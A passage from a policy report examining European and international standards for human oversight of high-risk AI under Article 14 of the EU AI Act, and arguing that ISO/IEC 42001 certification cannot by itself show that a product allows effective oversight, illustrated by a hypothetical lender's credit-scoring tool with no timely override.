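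The European text on human oversight has moved between documents, so its status is easy to get wrong. It was first part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, still referred providers to that draft in December 2025. In February 2026 the combined draft was with the Commission for review before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). JTC 21 then split it. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, dates a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight to 11 March. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed three parts, with human oversight alone in the third.

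CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, the draft that reached public enquiry in spring 2026, therefore covered only logging. The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, followed in the summer. Its British version came out on 30 July, and the German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October.

If it moves as fast as EN 18286, the quality management standard, the Commission could cite it around July 2027, leaving providers of Annex III systems about five months before Article 14 applies to them. EN 18286 was cited just under nine months after its enquiry ended, even though it failed to get the required approval in the enquiry. The July 2027 date is a rough guess from a single case, and human oversight may well be harder to agree on.

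The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's draft follows Article 14 closely. It lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. Clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it address point (b), and clauses on tools and training material for interpreting outputs address point (c). TS 8200 has little or nothing on these points. The draft also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. The robot would mainly need intervention after an alert, while the CV tool might need retrospective review, with somebody checking a sample of past rankings.

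Several clauses look testable on a particular product. One covers the required "reaction timeframe", and a tester can measure whether the robot's operator acts within it. For remote biometric identification, the draft has a clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed results, so a tester could try to release one without the required human reviews. Other clauses are harder to test. Good training material, for example, doesn't guarantee a competent overseer. The clause on biometric reviewers' competence covers people rather than the product, which could be a problem under the Commission's checklist, although Article 14(5) itself requires competent reviewers.

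The wording under each heading also matters a lot. "Testing for automation bias" could mean a test with a pass mark, or only a duty to run some test and record the result. The clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible needs similarly careful wording. Some systems act too fast for people to intervene, but a broad clause could bring back something like the exception that Parliament failed to get into the law.

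According to its stated scope, CEN-CENELEC's draft contains requirements and guidance and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its Annex ZA links it to the Act. TS 8200, which covers a different subject, has neither such an annex nor the draft's focus on people.

### SC 42's own guidance on oversight

SC 42 has also been working on human oversight. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, extends TS 8200 beyond controllability to "human control and monitoring of AI systems", with a human as the controller. National bodies began voting on the draft on 24 November 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the ballot closed in mid-February 2026. Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development in July.

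ISO/IEC 42105 will probably be the best international text for work on Article 14, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists its draft among the documents meant to guide compliance testing. But it is guidance, and the JRC states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 could still turn ISO/IEC 42105's recommendations into requirements in a later edition of the European standard. That would give industry some of the shared content it wants, though European drafters would have to set the pass criteria.

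## Whether a management-system standard can satisfy a product requirement

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which both Bitkom and the ICC want the EU to build on, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, unlike TS 8200 or the European oversight draft. Article 14's requirements apply to individual AI systems, so the industry case depends a good deal on whether evidence about an organisation can count as evidence about its product.

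### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, whatever its size. DIN describes the aim as helping the organisation to develop, provide or use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The work has roughly five steps:

1. **Scope.** The organisation decides which departments and AI systems its management system covers. A bank could include lending and leave out recruitment.
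2. **Risks.** It assesses the risks of its AI work and, in a separate exercise, the possible effects of its systems on individuals and society.
3. **Controls.** It chooses measures to deal with the risks and compares them with Annex A, a list of 38 controls on matters such as responsibilities, data and information for users. It can leave some out and add its own.
4. **Statement of applicability.** It lists the controls it has chosen and justifies what it included and what it left out.
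5. **Audit.** It audits itself, and managers review the results. If it wants a certificate, an independent certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether practice matches them. The auditors return about once a year and repeat the full audit after three.

A certificate is evidence that the management system met the standard, within its stated scope, at the time of the audit. This is useful because a certified company has at least had to decide who is responsible for what. But the certificate is not evidence that any particular AI system is accurate or fair, or that anyone can stop it. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for certification bodies, forbids putting a management-system mark on a product or using it in a way that suggests the product itself conforms.

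### The strong claim

The trade associations do not argue that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves compliance with Article 14. Anyone who wanted the standard to do that job would need an argument along these lines:

1. Effective oversight depends on how an organisation staffs, trains and empowers the people who do it.
2. A management system governs staffing, training and authority, and auditors can check it.
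3. Certification is therefore good evidence of effective oversight.

The first premise is largely true, but for most providers it concerns people who don't oversee the system. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, while Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system. If a software company sells a CV-ranking tool to an employer, the employer's recruiters oversee it, but the software company's certificate covers its own staff. A certificate held by the employer would be more relevant, but mainly to Article 26.

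The second premise is true to the extent that an auditor can check training records. The difficulty is what the organisation is trying to achieve with the training. In its 2024 brief, the JRC found a fundamental difference between existing international standards, which tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and the Act, which is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

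ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on individuals, and harm to customers is often bad for business too. But a company can also profit from a tool that harms customers. Suppose a lender earns €600 on a good loan and loses €6,000 on a default. A tool that wrongly refuses nine good applicants for every default it prevents still leaves the lender €600 better off, because it gives up €5,400 in earnings to avoid a €6,000 loss. The lender can record those refusals in its impact assessment and decide, rationally from its own point of view, that they are acceptable.

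The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because a sound process can produce a deficient product. Auditors look at samples and may never examine the product in question. Management systems also assume that things will go wrong and that the organisation will then correct them. But CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the European quality management standard, points out that the Act requires an AI system to comply when it goes on the market or into service.

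The Act's assessment procedure also checks the management system and the AI system separately. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. A provider that carries out its own assessment must verify that this management system meets Article 17, and must then examine the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets Articles 8 to 15. The second check would be unnecessary if a compliant management system were enough to show that the AI system complies.

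### A certified lender and a score that nobody can change in time

A hypothetical lender has built its own credit-scoring tool, so it is both provider and deployer. This is the best case for the strong claim because the same company designs the tool and employs the overseers. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers consumer lending. The risk assessment lists over-reliance on scores, and the lender has responded with a written policy allowing credit officers to depart from a score if they give a reason. Every officer takes a half-day course. The auditor reads the policy, checks the training records and interviews six officers, who all know the rules.

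But the tool has no override button. An officer who disagrees with a score has to email a form to the model team, which takes about three working days to change the score, but the tool sends the refusal letter after one hour. Officers have mostly stopped sending the forms, and last year they sent 11 for 40,000 applications.

Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. These officers can get a score changed, but only after the applicant has been refused and perhaps gone to a more expensive lender. It would be very hard to call that effective oversight. A tester could find the problem in an afternoon by inventing an applicant whose monthly income was entered as yearly income and trying to stop the refusal.

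A thorough auditor might find it too, since 11 forms is suspiciously few and ISO/IEC 42001 requires the lender to monitor performance and correct problems. But an auditor who missed it could still have done a good job, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an override to work before the decision takes effect. The lender could fix the tool by adding a button and holding each letter for a day, but it would have the same certificate before and after the fix.

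Conversely, a five-person start-up with no management system could sell a tool with an excellent override. The company would breach Article 17, but the tool might well meet Article 14.

### What the Commission and its researchers concluded about ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation set up an AI management system. However, it requested a new European standard because, it says, the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first sign of this objection to May 2024, when the Commission's AI Office described ISO/IEC 42001 as not fully aligned with the final Act.

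This finding concerns Article 17, not human oversight. The Commission did not need to rule on human oversight because it requested separate standards for oversight and quality management. Still, if ISO/IEC 42001 is a poor match for the Act's one requirement about management, it is unlikely to be a good match for a requirement about product design.

The JRC brief is somewhat less critical. It also found ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the Act in objectives and approach, but it described some of the technical and organisational clauses as relevant and said a new standard could refer to them. It called for the new standard to take a "product-centric view". The brief's disclaimer says it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, but the two agree on this point.

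Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not leave the provider free to make arbitrary decisions, such as which controls to select from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. That freedom makes sense in a standard meant for banks, hospitals and software companies. It works badly when conformity creates a legal presumption of compliance, because two providers could leave out different controls and still conform, and an authority would have to presume that both were compliant.

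### EN 18286, the standard written for the job

JTC 21 got approval to start work on the European replacement in October 2024. The draft was out for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. EN 18286 was published in July. The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was the first standard cited under the Act.

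In the enquiry draft, "quality" means compliance with the regulatory requirements, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes customers' expectations. The difference matters for products such as credit-scoring tools, where the customer is the bank but the person who needs protection is the applicant.

JTC 21 reused some of ISO/IEC 42001, much as the JRC had suggested. In the CEN-CENELEC draft, the clause on recording nonconformities is identical to the ISO/IEC one, and an annex maps the structure of one document to the other. The annex lists no ISO/IEC counterpart for the clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation and control, which includes monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines (two days if critical infrastructure is affected).

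For human oversight, the important part is Annex ZA, which sets the limits of the presumption of conformity. The draft's table lists:

- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation;
- Article 17(1), on the contents of the quality management system;
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale.

The table marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as not covered, and it omits Article 14. Another annex refers providers to prEN 18229-1 for Articles 12 to 14, because JTC 21 had not yet split off the oversight text.

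Article 17 names risk management as part of the quality management system, but the drafters count that point as covered in their table only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. If a process clause is not enough to meet the risk management requirement, it can hardly be enough for human oversight, which Article 17 does not list.

The final edition is very unlikely to have added Article 14, since JTC 21 sent a separate draft on oversight to enquiry the same summer. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the published standard as one part of a larger set and as a clearer route to conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". So even the European management standard that JTC 21 wrote specifically for the Act gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 14.

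*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), published on 23 July by BSI, the British standards body, says EN 18286 can help organisations "embed human oversight within AI systems" while providing presumption of conformity with the Act. The standard gave no such presumption at that point, because the Commission did not cite it until October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), published on 24 July, tied the standard more carefully to Article 17.

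The phrase about embedding oversight is defensible if it means that a provider has to plan for oversight along with the Act's other requirements. But a buyer could easily take it to mean, wrongly, that a conforming company's product has passed some test of oversight.

### What changed when Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 as valid from 1 April 2026, almost two years before the January 2028 publication date given in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue.

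BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the adoption left the requirements and guidance of the 2023 text unchanged, and BSI offers refunds to customers who bought the new edition by mistake. EVS has entered "None" in the field for related EU laws. The Irish catalogue entry, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), includes a general notice that only cited standards give a presumption of conformity.

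A supplier can now truthfully advertise certification to a European AI standard whose number will look much like "EN 18286" to a purchasing department. Buyers will have to ask which standard the certificate covers and, in either case, ask separately about human oversight.

### The weaker claim, that product requirements should fit existing management systems

Bitkom asks for technical requirements that fit existing management systems. This is more modest than claiming that a management-system standard can itself satisfy a product requirement, and much easier to defend. It allows for a separate oversight standard with its own tests, and the only remaining question is who inside the company makes sure the tests are done.

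The best reason to agree is that a product test covers the system only at the time of testing, while Article 14 applies for as long as the system is in use. The lender might fix its override in March and break it with a software update in June. Someone has to notice that the update affects the override, order a new test and stop the release if the override fails. This is ordinary management-system work, and without it, a test result under a product standard would quickly become outdated.

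The CEN-CENELEC draft EN 18286 shows how a management-system standard can connect to a product requirement. Under the draft, a provider identifies the legal requirements that apply to its system, selects technical specifications for meeting them, turns these into concrete requirements and verifies the result. For human oversight, the provider would identify Article 14 in the first step and select the oversight standard in the second. The draft does not require a separate management system, so a company can add these steps to its existing one. Article 17(3) expressly allows this for companies already under sector rules.

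The draft's example is medical devices. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard for the sector, and the drafters suggest building the AI requirements into their existing ISO 13485 processes. The sector also has product standards, such as IEC 60601-1, which among other things limits how much electric current may leak to the patient. The maker of an infusion pump uses ISO 13485 to organise design, purchasing and complaints, and tests the pump against IEC 60601-1. The manufacturer needs both standards because an ISO 13485 certificate does not show that the pump is electrically safe, and a good test result on one pump does not show that the next thousand will be built the same way.

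The comparison supports Bitkom, with one reservation. A company that has so far defined quality as customer satisfaction and risk as a threat to its own objectives would have to change what it measures, as well as update its manual, to add oversight to its existing management system.

Leakage current is also unusually easy to test because it can be measured against a numerical limit, whereas human oversight has no such number. A closer parallel is IEC 62366-1, on the usability of medical devices, which has the manufacturer identify user errors that could hurt someone and test the device with representative users. It sets no universal pass mark, so although it is a standard about a product, it consists largely of process requirements.

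The European oversight standard may well also focus on process. Even for accuracy, which is much easier to measure than oversight, the JRC doubted that standards could prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expected them to set out how a provider chooses a metric and shows that the choice is appropriate. It is therefore not enough for critics of ISO/IEC 42001 to object that it is about process, because the same objection would apply to much of what will replace it.

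The better test is whether the process must produce a result about the particular system. The hypothetical lender could satisfy a clause requiring a policy on human oversight without examining or changing its tool. It would have to examine the tool if a clause required it to measure how long a trained officer needs to reverse a score and to show that the officer can do so before the refusal goes out.
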